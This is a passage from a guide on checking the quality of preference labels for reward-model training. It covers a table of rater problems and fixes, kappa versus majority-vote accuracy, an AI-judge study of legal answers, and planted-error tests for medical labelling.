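| A few raters account for most errors on known pairs | Relabel their pairs |
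| Labels on the fixed set change after a certain date | Relabel the affected period, once the cause is clear |
| Raters disagree mainly about one question | Redesign that question and relabel the pairs that depend on it |
| Raters agree but miss planted errors | Redesign, with reference answers or expert raters |
| Raters prefer a longer response when the extra text is padding | Redesign, then test again with pairs that differ only in length |
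| Raters often change their own labels on repeated pairs | Check for fatigue, then allow ties or drop pairs that nobody has a view about |

Relabelling doesn't help if the rubric is wrong or unclear, because new raters will repeat the same mistakes. Their agreement with the old labels will then make those labels look correct.

No single kappa value is enough to decide whether labels are fit for training, because the accuracy of the final labels also depends on how many raters judge each pair. If the two options are equally common and raters make independent errors, a kappa of 0.43 means that a single label is right 83% of the time, a majority of three 92%, and a majority of five 96%. Kappa also falls when one option is much more common than the other, even if raters rarely disagree.

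A low agreement coefficient may have little effect on the training labels. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four AI judges assessed legal answers on several qualities. Fleiss' kappa was lower for faithfulness to the sources than for the other qualities, although the judges agreed 84.3% of the time. When the researchers rebuilt the preference labels from the independent judgements, the preferred response stayed the same in 91.7% of pairs and was reversed in 1.2%. Because the judges were models, their errors may be more alike than people's would be. But the same check works with human raters, and it shows how many training labels a disagreement changes.

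An agreement coefficient can be high even when all the raters make the same serious error, such as missing a drug interaction. A medical project would do better to set a limit on the rate of such errors before labelling begins. If its raters catch all 60 dangerous errors planted as a test, and those errors are typical of the main data, the designer can be about 95% confident that the raters miss fewer than 5% of such errors. If they miss one of the 60, that bound rises to nearly 8%.
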